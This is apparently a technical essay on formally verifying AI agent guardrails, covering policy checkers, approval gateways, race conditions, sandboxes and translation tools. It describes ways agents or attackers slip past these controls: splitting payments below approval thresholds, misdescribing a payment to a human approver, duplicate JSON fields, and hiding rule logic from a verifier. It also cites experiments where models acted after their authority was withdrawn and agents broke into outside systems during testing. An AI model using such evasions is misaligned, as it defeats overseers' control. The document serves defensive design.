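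The verifier runs before deployment, for instance as an automatic check on each proposed change. Enforcement while an agent runs is left to the system that evaluates the rule, such as Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines.

Google claims that every violation the tool reports is real and reproducible. The tool achieves this partly by returning "Inconclusive" when a rule depends on a custom function or outside variable that it can't interpret. A team must then decide whether an inconclusive result should block a release. If it doesn't block the release, an agent could get an unsafe rule past the check by moving the important part into a custom function. The tool also limits how deeply it examines structures such as nested lists, to reduce computation. In general, a bounded check can miss an error that appears only beyond the bound.

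### Enforcement at the AWS gateway

AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. In *Prove It, Part 2*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) explain that a gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call and blocks any without a matching `permit`. Before deployment, a solver looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect.

Amazon gives a ban on refunds over $1,000 as an example of a plain-English rule that the service can turn into policy. Such a rule limits each refund but not the total, so an agent could still issue ten refunds of $900. Buliani and colleagues claim that refund caps hold regardless of the prompt or any bugs in the customer's code. This is plausible for a cap on one refund, because the call itself contains the amount, but a daily limit would depend on whatever code supplies the day's total.

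AWS Greenlight, a newer service in preview, also helps companies write the rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, it blocks all tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and any routes to resources that the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a new rule, the company can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The AgentCore gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, enforces the rules, in both cases outside the software that runs the agent. Support for multi-agent systems is only planned.

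According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claimed at the launch that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. A gateway can stop every call that breaks a formal rule, provided that all calls pass through it and it works correctly. But the model can misinterpret a company's documents earlier, when it turns them into that rule. A solver can find a contradiction between two drafted rules, but it can't detect that both misstate the same procedure. Greenlight also infers rules from agents' past behaviour, which may include unnoticed mistakes.

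### From written rules to formal ones

*AutoCedar* (2026) gives some idea of how often the translation goes wrong. The system derives a formal target from the written requirements and material that people have reviewed. A language model then writes a Cedar policy, and Cedar's tools return any failures with counterexamples until the policy meets the target. When the researchers supplied the target, the system met it in all 221 benchmark tasks. To measure how well the system captured the intent, they used 200 cases with a known correct policy. The system's policy was equivalent to the correct one in 89.0% of these cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Most of the remaining difficulty therefore probably lies in choosing the target.

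Mondl and colleagues, at the company Sondera, translated an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Their program derives a schema from the agent's tools, and a language model writes Cedar rules to fit it. Cedar's tools reject syntax errors, conflicts and rules that can never apply. Another language model judges whether the rules match the original text, so no proof covers that match. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they concern matters such as the agent's clinical reasoning.

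To test the rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for such agents, with three sets of tools. Cedar can block only tool calls, so the informative runs are those in which the agent tried to write to a record:

| Agent's tools | Blocked runs with writes, ordinary tasks | Blocked runs with writes, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
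| Typed tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Typed tools with hand-written checks | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

The last column adds up to 99 of 99. In a press release, Sondera (2026) described this result as blocking every unsafe write attempt by an adversarial agent. The paper counts runs rather than individual writes, and it counts a run as a violation because the Cedar rules blocked it. In the 32 adversarial runs with hand-written checks, the agent broke none of the 23 rules that earlier researchers had coded.

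The rules also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs with writes, or about 98%. A single rule that denied all writes would also have scored 99 of 99. The blocks weren't necessarily wrong, because the policy requires the user's confirmation before any write, and the two rules that check for it fired most often. In a live session, an agent could have responded to a denial by asking for confirmation, but the agents in these recorded runs could not. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured coverage of the policy, not whether agents could still do their work.

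The press release also describes the enforcement as stateful, although Cedar itself is stateless. Ordinary code outside Cedar reads the conversation and adds facts to each request, such as whether a write repeats an earlier one. One rule forbids prescribing a drug until the user has confirmed an allergy check. The outside code records this confirmation when it finds a word such as "allergy", "checked" or "none" in the user's messages. Depending on the exact pattern, "nobody has checked her allergies" might count as confirmation, and Cedar would then apply the rule correctly to false information.

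### A valid proof of a wrong verdict

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to judge what an agent has already done. A language model breaks the user's request into small questions about the run. A parser answers those it can from structured data, and a model answers the rest. The system then writes the answers and the rules as a Dafny program, which Z3 checks.

In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, and if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that leaves on 15 March and lands on the 16th, and a $300 hotel stay from the 15th. The $750 total is within the budget, but the hotel stay starts a day early, so the verdict is *unsafe*.

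Now suppose that the model takes the departure date for the arrival date. The Dafny program might then be:

```
const hasFlight := true
const total := 750
const budget := 800
const arrival := 15    // the flight actually lands on the 16th
const checkin := 15

lemma TripIsSafe()
  ensures total <= budget
  ensures hasFlight ==> checkin >= arrival
{}
```

Dafny can prove this lemma, because 750 ≤ 800 and 15 ≥ 15. The proof is valid, but the verdict is wrong because the lemma uses the wrong date. With the correct date, the second condition would be 15 ≥ 16 and the proof would fail. A parser would probably read the date correctly from a labelled field, but extracting it from an email that mentions an overnight flight would need a model.

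The rule in the example also differs from the request. The user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but `checkin >= arrival` also accepts a hotel that starts on the 17th, which would leave the traveller without a room for a night. The solver can't detect specification errors like this either.

This proof covers one run with fixed values, whereas a comparison of two Cedar policies covers every possible request. A few `if` tests in Python would give the same answer for the same facts. Zhou and colleagues found, however, that their system did better on all three benchmarks than a model that writes Python checks. They credit the formal proof, but the careful division into small questions seems a likelier reason.

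With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the system's verdicts agreed with a majority vote of three language models for 72% to 84% of runs on a general safety benchmark, depending on which agent it judged, and for 90% to 97% on a benchmark of deceptive agents. Claude Opus 4.5 was itself one of the three voting models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to the models that break down the request and extract the facts.

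AWS tries to catch such errors in a related service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's rules. Buliani and colleagues explain that several models translate the same answer into logic, and the solver returns a verdict only if the translations agree. Otherwise the service reports that the text is ambiguous. AWS claims that in one benchmark, over 99% of the answers its service marked valid really were valid. Repeated translation should catch occasional slips, but not a misreading that all the models share.

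## The unverified code that carries out decisions

Suppose the refund agent proposes a refund of 6,000 cents, `decide` returns Execute, and the shell asks the payment provider to send the money. The proof establishes that 6,000 is within both limits for the state that the shell supplied. The shop's real spending stays within its limits only if five more things are true:

1. The parser produced the action that the model meant, and the rest of the program uses that same action.
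2. No payment can happen without passing through `decide`.
3. The state given to `decide` was current, and remained so until the payment.
4. The executor, the effectful code that makes the payment, did exactly what `decide` approved.
5. The shell recorded the result.

### Where verified systems have failed

The best direct evidence on such assumptions comes from distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written in Coq (now called Rocq). Each has a verified core and an unverified "shim layer" that handles the network and the disk, much like an agent's shell.

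The search took more than eight months. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, guessed where an assumption might be wrong, and wrote tests. One tool duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

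| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | A request containing a line break ran as two commands |
| Shim layer, disk | 3 | A server erased its old snapshot before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | A server ran out of stack memory while helping another to catch up |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still verified after a seven-line change disabled its protection against duplicate requests |
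| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported programs as verified when the prover had crashed |

None of the 16 bugs was in the distributed protocols, which were the main subject of the proofs. The bug trackers of four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but the locations of the bugs are still informative. The faulty interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim bugs.

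The study covers only three research prototypes, so its 16 bugs don't give a general error rate. IronFleet's developers also disputed one of the specification bugs because they never meant to promise protection against duplicates. Nine of the 11 shim bugs could crash or hang a server, which would often be harmless in a refund agent because a stopped agent issues no refunds. But five of the 11 could produce wrong results.

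Fonseca and colleagues then built a test kit for only the interface code, the specifications and the tools, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A shop could similarly test its refund shell by duplicating messages and making writes fail, without having to retest `decide`.

### One text, two readings

The line-break bug was in Verdi, whose server used line breaks and spaces to separate commands but didn't escape those inside a client's data. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first. The server sent two answers where the client expected one, and from then on the client received each answer one command late.

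A parser can misread an amount without invalidating the proof. If the model writes "60.00" and the parser reads this as 60 cents instead of 6,000, the customer gets too little, but the limits still hold because `decide` checks the 60 cents it receives. The arbitrary-output assumption covers a misread amount as well as a badly chosen one.

The limits fail when two parts of the program parse the same text differently. Suppose the model's JSON contains the field `amount` twice, first with 6,000 and then with 60,000. The parser keeps the first value, and `decide` approves it. If the shell then forwards the original text and the payment provider keeps the last value, the provider pays 60,000. The shell can avoid this by building its request from the typed action instead of forwarding the text.

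*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a related attack in which a call contains an `amount` of 10,000 and a `total` of −10,000, so a check that adds them gets zero. The paper's gateway accepts only a fixed list of typed arguments for each tool, allows at most one amount, and never adds amounts together.

### Effect exclusivity

Moon and Varshney's guarantee about real effects depends on effect exclusivity, which here means that no payment bypasses `decide`. The proof of `decide` can't establish this, because the model doesn't include payments made by another route.

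The refund agent could have many such routes, and any one of them is enough. A developer may have left a test script containing the payment key on the machine. A general file-reading tool may be able to open the file that holds the key. A browser tool may still be logged in to the payment provider's website.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) turns the assumption into a maintenance task. Whoever runs the system keeps an inventory of all credentials, network addresses, processes and connections that could produce a protected effect, and each of them must lead through the checking component. The prototype checks a deployment against the inventory but can't discover routes missing from it. The task is easier if only the executor holds the payment key, because the maintainer can then concentrate on who can read or use that key.

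### Two refunds at once

Now suppose that effect exclusivity holds, and two customers complain at the same moment. The shop has refunded 43,000 cents today, and the agent proposes 6,000 for each of them. Two copies of the shell handle the proposals:

| Step | Refund A | Refund B | Recorded total | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 43,000 | | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| 2 | | Reads 43,000 | 43,000 | 43,000 |
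| 3 | `decide`: 49,000 ≤ 50,000, Execute | | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| 4 | | `decide`: 49,000 ≤ 50,000, Execute | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| 5 | Pays 6,000, writes 49,000 | | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| 6 | | Pays 6,000, writes 49,000 | 49,000 | 55,000 |

Both verdicts are correct for the state that `decide` received, but the shop has paid 55,000. The lemma `StaysWithinLimit` is also still true, but it doesn't apply to this run because it covers only runs in which each decision starts from the state that the previous one left.

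The recorded total is only 49,000, which makes matters worse because it would allow another refund of 1,000. If each copy of the shell had added 6,000 to the stored total instead of overwriting it, the total would at least be 55,000.

The shop can repair this by having the database test the limit and change the total in one step, before any money moves:

```
UPDATE budget
SET spent = spent + 6000
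WHERE id = 'refunds' AND spent + 6000 <= 50000;
```

The database changes one row if the condition holds and none otherwise. The shell pays only if a row has changed. Refund A raises the total to 49,000. Refund B would then raise it to 55,000, which fails the condition, so no row changes and the shell refers the case to a human. This is an atomic reservation, in which the shell sets the money aside in one indivisible step before spending it.

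The drawback is that the limit is now in the database query, which nobody has proved correct, and someone could change it there but not in `decide`. A version number avoids this:

```
UPDATE budget
SET spent = 49000, version = 18
WHERE id = 'refunds' AND version = 17;
```

Here the shell reads the total together with its version, runs `decide`, and saves the new total only if the version has not changed. Both refunds start from version 17, but only the first update succeeds. The shell then reloads the state for the second refund, finds 49,000, and calls `decide` again, which returns Escalate. Every saved total now comes from a verified step applied to the current state, as the lemma requires.

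Either repair adds the database to the trusted base. The database must carry out the test and the write as one step, even under heavy load, and must not lose a completed write in a crash. All copies of the shell must use the same row, not a delayed replica, and nobody may restore an old backup without correcting the total. Tong and colleagues also include their SQLite database in the trusted base, but they run it on a single trusted machine and don't claim the guarantee for a database spread over several regions.

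### Approvals that expire

Facts other than money spent can also change between a decision and its effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, a user approved `sh ./script.sh`, and someone rewrote the script before the agent ran it. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product executed something the approval didn't cover, such as a command with arguments that the approval dialog had left out.

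Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check the approval in the same atomic step as the effect. A theorem proved in Lean shows that if every write passes through the checking component, and each write happens in one indivisible step with its check, then every recorded effect had a complete and valid justification at the moment of the write. Counterexamples show that an unauthorized effect can get through if the component acts on an earlier check after someone has withdrawn the approval, or if a write bypasses the component. The proofs are about a model and don't establish that the Python services behave like it.

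Besides checking that each fact is current, the system has to check that all the evidence belongs to the same approval. Suppose someone approves a change to a support ticket at version 7, and the ticket then moves to version 8. A second person approves the change for version 8 but then withdraws that approval. One test finds a live approval (the first), and another finds a document that names the current version (the second). Both tests pass, although no live approval covers version 8.

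When one service stores the approvals and another makes the change, no single database step can cover both. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use permit with an expiry time, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. An unused permit stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval, so a short expiry time reduces the risk of a change being made after withdrawal but doesn't eliminate it.

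A shop can't rely on the model to notice that an approval or its conditions have changed. In one experiment, five models had instructions to act only while the approval and its conditions still held, and one of these then changed partway through the task. When nothing signaled the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With an explicit notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Sonnet 5.5 in none. When the models could learn of the change only by looking up the status themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol usually looked it up and acted without authority in two runs, but Sonnet 5.5 still did so in 22.

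### Doing exactly what was approved

An executor can also receive a permitted action and carry it out wrongly. Suppose an agent proposes to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file in a directory where it may write. The decision logic approves the edit, but someone has inserted a line near the top of the file since the agent proposed it, so the executor overwrites the wrong lines and reports success.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls this a silent failure, as opposed to a clean failure, in which the agent gets an error message and can try again. To measure silent failures, Althoubi specified the correct result of each action before running anything. The edits came from 640 planned changes to 224 Python files. Each change was written in several edit formats, and many of the edits were applied after the file's indentation or line numbers had shifted.

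Edits that located code by line number failed silently in 99.1% of the disturbed cases. Edits that named a function changed a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even in an undisturbed file. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced never failed silently, as long as the executor required an exact, unique match. An executor that rejected doubtful matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the disturbed single edits, compared with 98% for one that accepted approximate matches.

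Althoubi built a checker for shell commands that tests whether the syntax is valid, whether the program exists, and whether the options appear in the program's help text. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two tests caught half of all errors with no false alarms. However, they use `bash -n` and `which`, the same tools used to confirm that the faulty commands were faulty, so the tests were guaranteed a perfect score.

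The errors in both experiments were artificial. Althoubi tested only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, and all of them were valid, so the results don't show how often agents make such mistakes. The method also assumes that the agent isn't malicious and that the executor runs each action as checked. A checker like this can make such an executor more reliable, but its guarantee doesn't cover an executor that ignores the check or a valid command that deletes the wrong thing.

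### Binding a human's approval to one call

When `decide` returns Escalate, a human must review the action. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 8,000, the supervisor agrees, and the agent then sends a call for 80,000 with the approval attached. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether agent frameworks allow this. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could measure, three ran only what the approver had seen, one could be made to run a different call by anyone able to write to its stored sessions, and four allowed the call to change after approval. LangGraph, for example, runs whatever arguments are in its stored state when the session resumes.

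Their reference design, a gateway called ASU, works as follows:

1. The gateway converts the tool call into a standard form that includes every argument, and stores it.
2. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes.
3. It shows the stored call on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user agrees, a key on the phone signs the digest.
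5. The gateway runs the stored call, once. If the agent has sent different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses.

Kodathala and colleagues modelled this protocol in Tamarin, a tool that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Their main result is that the gateway runs a call only if the human approved exactly that call. This result depends on three assumptions: the human decides based on the trusted part of the display, not the agent's explanation; only the phone's owner can register the first key; and the page on the phone shows the same call that the phone signs.

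Tamarin found an attack whenever any one hypothesis was removed, and the lemmas that needed that hypothesis became false. Without the first hypothesis, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the human approves it. The weaker lemma that the phone signed the digest of the real payment still holds, so the signature is genuine even though the human misunderstood what it was for. Tamarin checks the protocol but not the 5,600 lines of Python that implement the gateway, which have only been tested.

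Experiments with simulated approvers are consistent with the role of the first hypothesis. In 609 attack scenarios where the agent lied about its request, the attack succeeded 54% of the time if the approver saw only the agent's description, and 3% if a careful approver saw the gateway's display. The display made no difference for an approver who believed the agent's text whenever it was on the screen. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks from the description and 98% from the display. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No humans took part, so the study provides no evidence about how carefully a human supervisor would read the display.

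An attacker can also avoid triggering an approval by splitting a large payment into smaller ones that are each below the threshold. This always succeeded when the gateway checked each payment separately, and never when it kept a running total. Like the refund budget, the running total is shared state and must be updated atomically.

### When the result is unknown

The last assumption is that the shell records what happened. Verdi also had a bug here. If a restarting server couldn't open its saved snapshot, even because of a temporary shortage of memory, it treated the snapshot as missing and continued as if the earlier operations had never taken place. A refund shell with the same bug would restart with `spent` at zero, and `decide` would correctly approve another 50,000 cents.

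A lost reply is harder to handle, as in L3M's case of a crash after an effect but before it is recorded. Suppose the shell reserves 6,000 cents, raising the total to 49,000, and sends the refund, but no reply arrives. The shell might assume that the payment failed, cancel the reservation and make a new refund. If the first request was only slow, the customer receives 12,000 cents while the record shows 6,000. Giving each refund a unique number doesn't prevent this if the replacement has a new number.

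In AID-Guard, the money stays reserved while the outcome is unknown. The system first queries the provider about the original request and records the payment if it went through. It may cancel the reservation or make one replacement payment only if there is evidence that no payment happened and that the provider can no longer carry out the original request. If the provider can't guarantee this, the system keeps the money reserved and doesn't retry. A lost reply can therefore make the recorded total too high for a while, but not too low.

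Tong and colleagues tested the recovery rules against two commercial services and saw no duplicates in 40 sequences in which a replacement followed a cancelled request, 30 races between confirming and cancelling a payment, and 10 recoveries from a crash. The samples are small, and the result also depends on the provider keeping its promises about cancelled requests. The strictest version, which limits the agent to what an exact, pre-approved list permits, lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points.

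### A sandbox beneath the decision logic

A sandbox, such as Docker or Firecracker, uses the operating system or a virtual machine to restrict what a process can do. Moon and Varshney's advice to put one beneath the verified layer makes sense because each covers failures that the other can't. `decide` can distinguish a refund of 6,000 from one of 60,000, but a sandbox can't, because both use the same kind of network connection. However, a sandbox can stop a process from making any connection outside a given list, including connections that are never passed to `decide`.

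The sandbox therefore helps most with effect exclusivity. The shop could run the agent in a container with no payment key and a single network route, to a separate process that contains `decide` and the executor. A forgotten script in the container then can't pay anyone, and an attacker who takes over the parser gains little more than the ability to propose refunds. Some sandboxes can also undo changes after an error, but Althoubi points out that this doesn't help with a silent failure, because no error occurs to trigger the undo.

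A sandbox needs correct configuration as well as correct code. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had broken into real outside systems during testing, in Anthropic's case because evaluations were misconfigured. The shop can test its container's isolation by trying to reach the payment provider from inside it, and should repeat the test whenever someone changes the network settings or adds a tool.

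## Translating programs into and out of proof tools

A shop is more likely to write its refund agent in TypeScript or Python than in Dafny, so a translation tool has to connect the code that runs with the code that the proof is about. The tool can translate existing TypeScript into Dafny for the proof, while the TypeScript remains the code that runs. Alternatively, a programmer can write and verify the function in a proof language, then use a tool to translate it into runnable code.

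A translation error breaks the guarantee in both directions. It can hide an existing bug on the way into the proof tool, or introduce a new one on the way out. Suppose the function `decide` should deny a refund of zero, which takes the test `amount <= 0`. If a programmer mistakenly writes `amount < 0` in TypeScript and a faulty translator emits `amount <= 0` in Dafny, Dafny proves the contract, but the agent approves refunds of zero. If the programmer instead writes and proves `amount <= 0` in Dafny and a faulty translator emits `amount < 0` in TypeScript, the agent again approves refunds of zero.

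A translation tool can make the running program worse only if it produces the running code, not if it only supplies input to a proof. For translation in either direction, running both versions on the same inputs, as Cedar's developers do with their Lean model and Rust code, would expose the error if the inputs include zero.

### From TypeScript to Dafny or Lean

LemmaScript, a toolchain from the company Midspiral, translates TypeScript into Dafny or Lean. With Midspiral's earlier tool, according to Socket's page *lemmafit*, the programmer writes business logic in Dafny, and the tool compiles the verified code to TypeScript. In the April 2026 Midspiral newsletter *LemmaScript, Discord, BugBash, and more!*, fernanda writes that the company wanted a closer match between the proved code and the code that already runs, without adding Dafny's runtime library to existing projects.

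In LemmaScript's style, the refund function might look like this:

```
//@ ensures \result == "Execute" ==> 0 < amount && amount <= s.cap
//@ ensures \result == "Execute" ==> s.spent + amount <= s.limit
function decide(s: State, amount: number): Verdict {
  if (amount <= 0 || amount > s.cap) return "Deny";
  if (s.spent + amount > s.limit) return "Escalate";
  return "Execute";
}
```

Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)* sets out how such a file, say `refund.ts`, gets to a proof in Dafny:

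1. The programmer writes the contract in comments that begin with `//@`. TypeScript ignores comments, so the agent runs exactly as before.
2. The command `lsc gen` translates the function and its contract into Dafny. It writes a file `refund.dfy.gen`, which the tool can regenerate at any time, and a working copy called `refund.dfy`.
3. A person or a language model adds whatever Dafny needs to complete the proof, such as assertions and helper lemmas, to the working copy.
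4. LemmaScript compares the two files. The working copy may contain extra lines, but it may not change or drop anything in the generated file.
5. Dafny checks the working copy.

The comparison in step 4 matters most when a language model writes the proof. A model that can't prove a postcondition might delete it, or change the translated function until the proof works. Either change would show up as a missing or altered line.

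An added line can also do harm. If someone inserts `requires false` above the body of the translated function, the contract holds trivially because no call can meet that precondition. Other Dafny code that calls the function would fail to verify, but calls from unverified TypeScript wouldn't be checked against the precondition. An added `assume` statement or axiom could have a similar effect. The additions-only rule by itself allows all of these, so a reviewer should search the added lines for them. Midspiral reports that the proof for one case study, a card game with 753 proof obligations, contains no assumptions or axioms.

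With Lean, LemmaScript generates the types and definitions in two files, and people or models write the specifications and proofs in two separate files.

The TypeScript can also change after the proof is finished. If someone deletes `amount <= 0 ||` from the first test, the old Dafny file would still pass verification because it still contains the deleted code. Midspiral supplies a workflow for continuous integration, the automatic checks that run on every proposed change. The workflow regenerates the Dafny code, verifies it, and fails the build if any committed file is out of date. The developer then has to regenerate the file, and Dafny rejects the new version because the postcondition no longer holds for −3,000.

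This workflow checks only the files on a list that the developer maintains, so a new file stays unverified until someone adds it. By default, it also fetches the current development version of LemmaScript rather than a fixed one, so the translator, which is part of the trusted base, can change between two builds of an unchanged program. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists 20 releases of LemmaScript between 10 July and 14 November 2026, so a careful project would pin the version.

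Midspiral has since added a command for preconditions, `lsc guard`. Suppose the programmer writes `//@ requires 0 < amount` and leaves that test out of the function. The command generates a second module, `refund.guarded.ts`, with a wrapper that checks the precondition at runtime and catches a proposal of −3,000. Midspiral advises importing these wrappers at the application's boundaries. If a programmer imports the original function there by mistake, nothing checks the amount.

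### Verified parts of coding agents

Midspiral reports more than 20 case studies, several of them in coding agents. One is about pi, an agent written in TypeScript. When a conversation grows too long for the model, pi discards everything before a chosen cut point. If the cut removes a tool call but keeps its result, the model provider rejects the whole history. Midspiral proved that the two functions pi uses to select the cut point never choose such a cut.

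The proof has only four obligations, but it needs a precondition about the order in which a stored session pairs tool calls with their results. The original code relied on this order without an explicit contract. Other code in pi must maintain the order, and the theorem doesn't show that it does.

One type in pi also couldn't be translated, because its definition depended on imports that LemmaScript couldn't access. LemmaScript represents such a type as a black box. The proof can pass a value of this type along but can't assume anything about its contents. This is the same precaution as the arbitrary-output assumption, applied to source code instead of a model.

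Midspiral also proved properties of pi's version-number comparison and of two functions that shorten tool output. None of these functions decides whether pi may run a command, so the proofs don't restrict what the agent does, though they make a session less likely to break down.

The case study of henri, a smaller coding agent, is closer to the refund example. The TypeScript version of henri has a function, also called `decide`, that the running agent calls before every tool call. Midspiral proved that `decide` allows a call exactly when a separate definition of permission does. It also proved that the rule that automatically allows file access in the current directory never accepts a path that leads out of that directory through `..`. The verified code resolves the `..` steps itself and relies on unverified code only to make the path absolute and split it at the slashes. As in L3M, the proof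 doesn't cover symbolic links.

The work on henri also fixed a bug. Extensions can add tools to henri, and the original program combined their tool lists without checking for duplicates, so two extensions could add tools with the same name. The verified version guarantees that names are unique. To translate this function, Midspiral set LemmaScript to treat a tool as a record with only a name. A real tool also contains the function that carries out its work, which the proof does not cover.

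In both agents, the proof is about source code that runs. In its study of Guardians, the plan checker based on Meijer's article, Midspiral instead rewrote the checker's core in TypeScript and proved that this version never accepts a plan in which data from a protected source reaches a forbidden destination. An unverified adapter connects the new core to workflows in Guardians' own format, and tests compare the new core's results with those of the existing Python program. The proof does not cover the Python program, so its users have only the evidence from these tests.

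All of this comes from the developers, who call the tool a preview whose semantics are still changing. Midspiral's companion tool, *lemmascript-claimcheck*, addresses the separate question of whether a contract matches its plain-English description.

### When the same type means different things

A translator can get every test and branch right and still misrepresent the program, because corresponding types may allow different values in the two languages. Dafny's `int` has no largest value, while a TypeScript `number` is a 64-bit floating-point number. The *num type* documentation for Kipper, a language that compiles to TypeScript, gives the largest safe whole number as 9,007,199,254,740,991, or 2^53 − 1, and shows that larger numbers lose precision.

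A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, so between 2^53 and 2^54 it can represent only even integers. The first integer lost is 2^53 + 1, which lies halfway between two even integers and rounds to 2^53 under the default rounding rule.

Suppose the shop's limit is 2^53 cents, it has already refunded exactly that much, and the agent proposes one more cent:

- In Dafny, spent + amount is 2^53 + 1. This is over the limit, so `decide` returns Escalate.
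- In TypeScript, spent + amount evaluates to 2^53. This isn't over the limit, so `decide` returns Execute.

The recorded total also stays at 2^53, because floating-point rounding discards the added one. The agent could keep refunding one cent at a time forever. The Dafny proof is correct, but it is about integers, and the running program uses floating-point numbers.

A limit of 2^53 cents is about 90 trillion dollars, so no shop will reach it with money. Identifiers are a more realistic risk. Willison (2023), in *13th January 2023*, mentions that JavaScript, which uses the same numbers as TypeScript, can't handle numbers like 1612850010110005250 and calls this the tweet ID problem. At that size, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 256 apart. If the shop's account numbers were that large, Dafny could prove an allowlist check correct for integers, but the running program might accept an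 account that isn't on the list because its number rounds to the same value as a listed one.

`NaN`, short for "not a number", also has type `number` and is even more dangerous for the refund agent. If the model writes the amount as "6,000" and the shell converts it with `Number`, the comma makes the result `NaN`. Every ordering comparison with `NaN` is false. The TypeScript version of `decide` checks whether the amount is at most zero, whether it is above the cap, and whether the new total is above the limit. All three checks are false, so it returns Execute.

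The payment provider will probably reject a refund of `NaN`. But if the shell adds the amount to the total anyway, `spent` becomes `NaN`, and the check against the daily limit no longer blocks any refunds. For the rest of the day, the agent can make any number of refunds, each up to the cap. A proof over the integers can't cover this case, because `NaN` isn't an integer.

The earlier comparison favoured a total function over a precondition with a check in front. Here the precondition does better, since a guard that tests `0 < amount` finds it false for `NaN` and stops the call. The total function can be repaired by turning its tests round, so that it returns Execute only if all the required comparisons are true:

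```
if (Number.isSafeInteger(amount) && 0 < amount && amount <= s.cap
    && s.spent + amount <= s.limit) return "Execute";
```

The first test also rejects fractions. To rule out rounding, the shop can require the cap and the limit to be whole numbers no larger than 2^52, and the recorded total to be a whole number between zero and the limit. The total plus an amount within the cap is then at most 2^53, and floating-point addition of whole numbers is exact up to that point. TypeScript's arithmetic therefore agrees with Dafny's, and the integer proof applies to the running code. TypeScript's `bigint` type, which has no upper bound, would also avoid the rounding.

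Whether a LemmaScript proof has either gap depends on how the tool translates `number`. Midspiral's overview shows an annotation, `//@ type i nat`, that makes a variable a natural number, and leaves the full rules to a separate specification. Dafny's `nat` has no upper bound, so unless the tool adds one, a proof about that variable also covers values that TypeScript can't represent. Anyone who relies on LemmaScript for amounts or identifiers should check the translation rules first.

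In its example, *Thales*, another translator from a subset of TypeScript to Lean, turns a function that takes a name and an age into a Lean function of a `String` and an `Int`. Using `Int` is harmless for ages if something keeps out fractions and `NaN`. Account numbers would also need a range check.

### Python and the gate in front of the proof

Python's integers have no upper limit, so they represent 2^53 + 1 exactly. But a programmer can define a subclass of `int` in which `>` always returns false, and an amount of that class would get past the test against the cap. An accident is more likely with Python's Booleans, which are also a subclass of `int`. If the model's JSON contains `"amount": true`, Python treats the value as 1, and a Python version of `decide` approves a refund of one cent.

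VeriPy, which Lwin (2026), in *VeriPy*, presents as a workflow for annotated Python, deals with this by admitting only exact built-in types or explicit models of other objects. Contracts and loop invariants stand in comments that begin with `#@`, and the original statements stay as they are. A type checker examines the program first. An admission step then rejects any syntax or operation that VeriPy can't translate. A call to an imported function needs an explicit model of that function, since an import alone gives the proof nothing to rely on. (Python has other translators as well, among them *PastaLean* (2026), which targets Lean.)

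Lwin's main example is a function from Django, a web framework, that writes a number in base 36, using the digits 0 to 9 and a to z. Django uses it to encode timestamps in password-reset tokens. To convert 100, the function divides it by 36, which gives 2 with remainder 28. The digit for 28 is *s*, and the quotient 2 is already a digit, so the result is *2s*.

The proof rests on a loop invariant. At every point, the correct encoding of the original number equals the encoding of what remains, followed by the digits written so far. For example, after the function first divides 100, 2 remains and *s* has been written, and the encoding of 100 is the encoding of 2 followed by *s*. When nothing remains, the written digits are therefore the full encoding of the original number.

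### Comparing old and new versions

An earlier version of the Django function used a different algorithm, and VeriPy proved that the two agree. The claim has this form, where A(x) means that a version accepts the input x, and M(x) is its outcome, either a returned value or a type of error:

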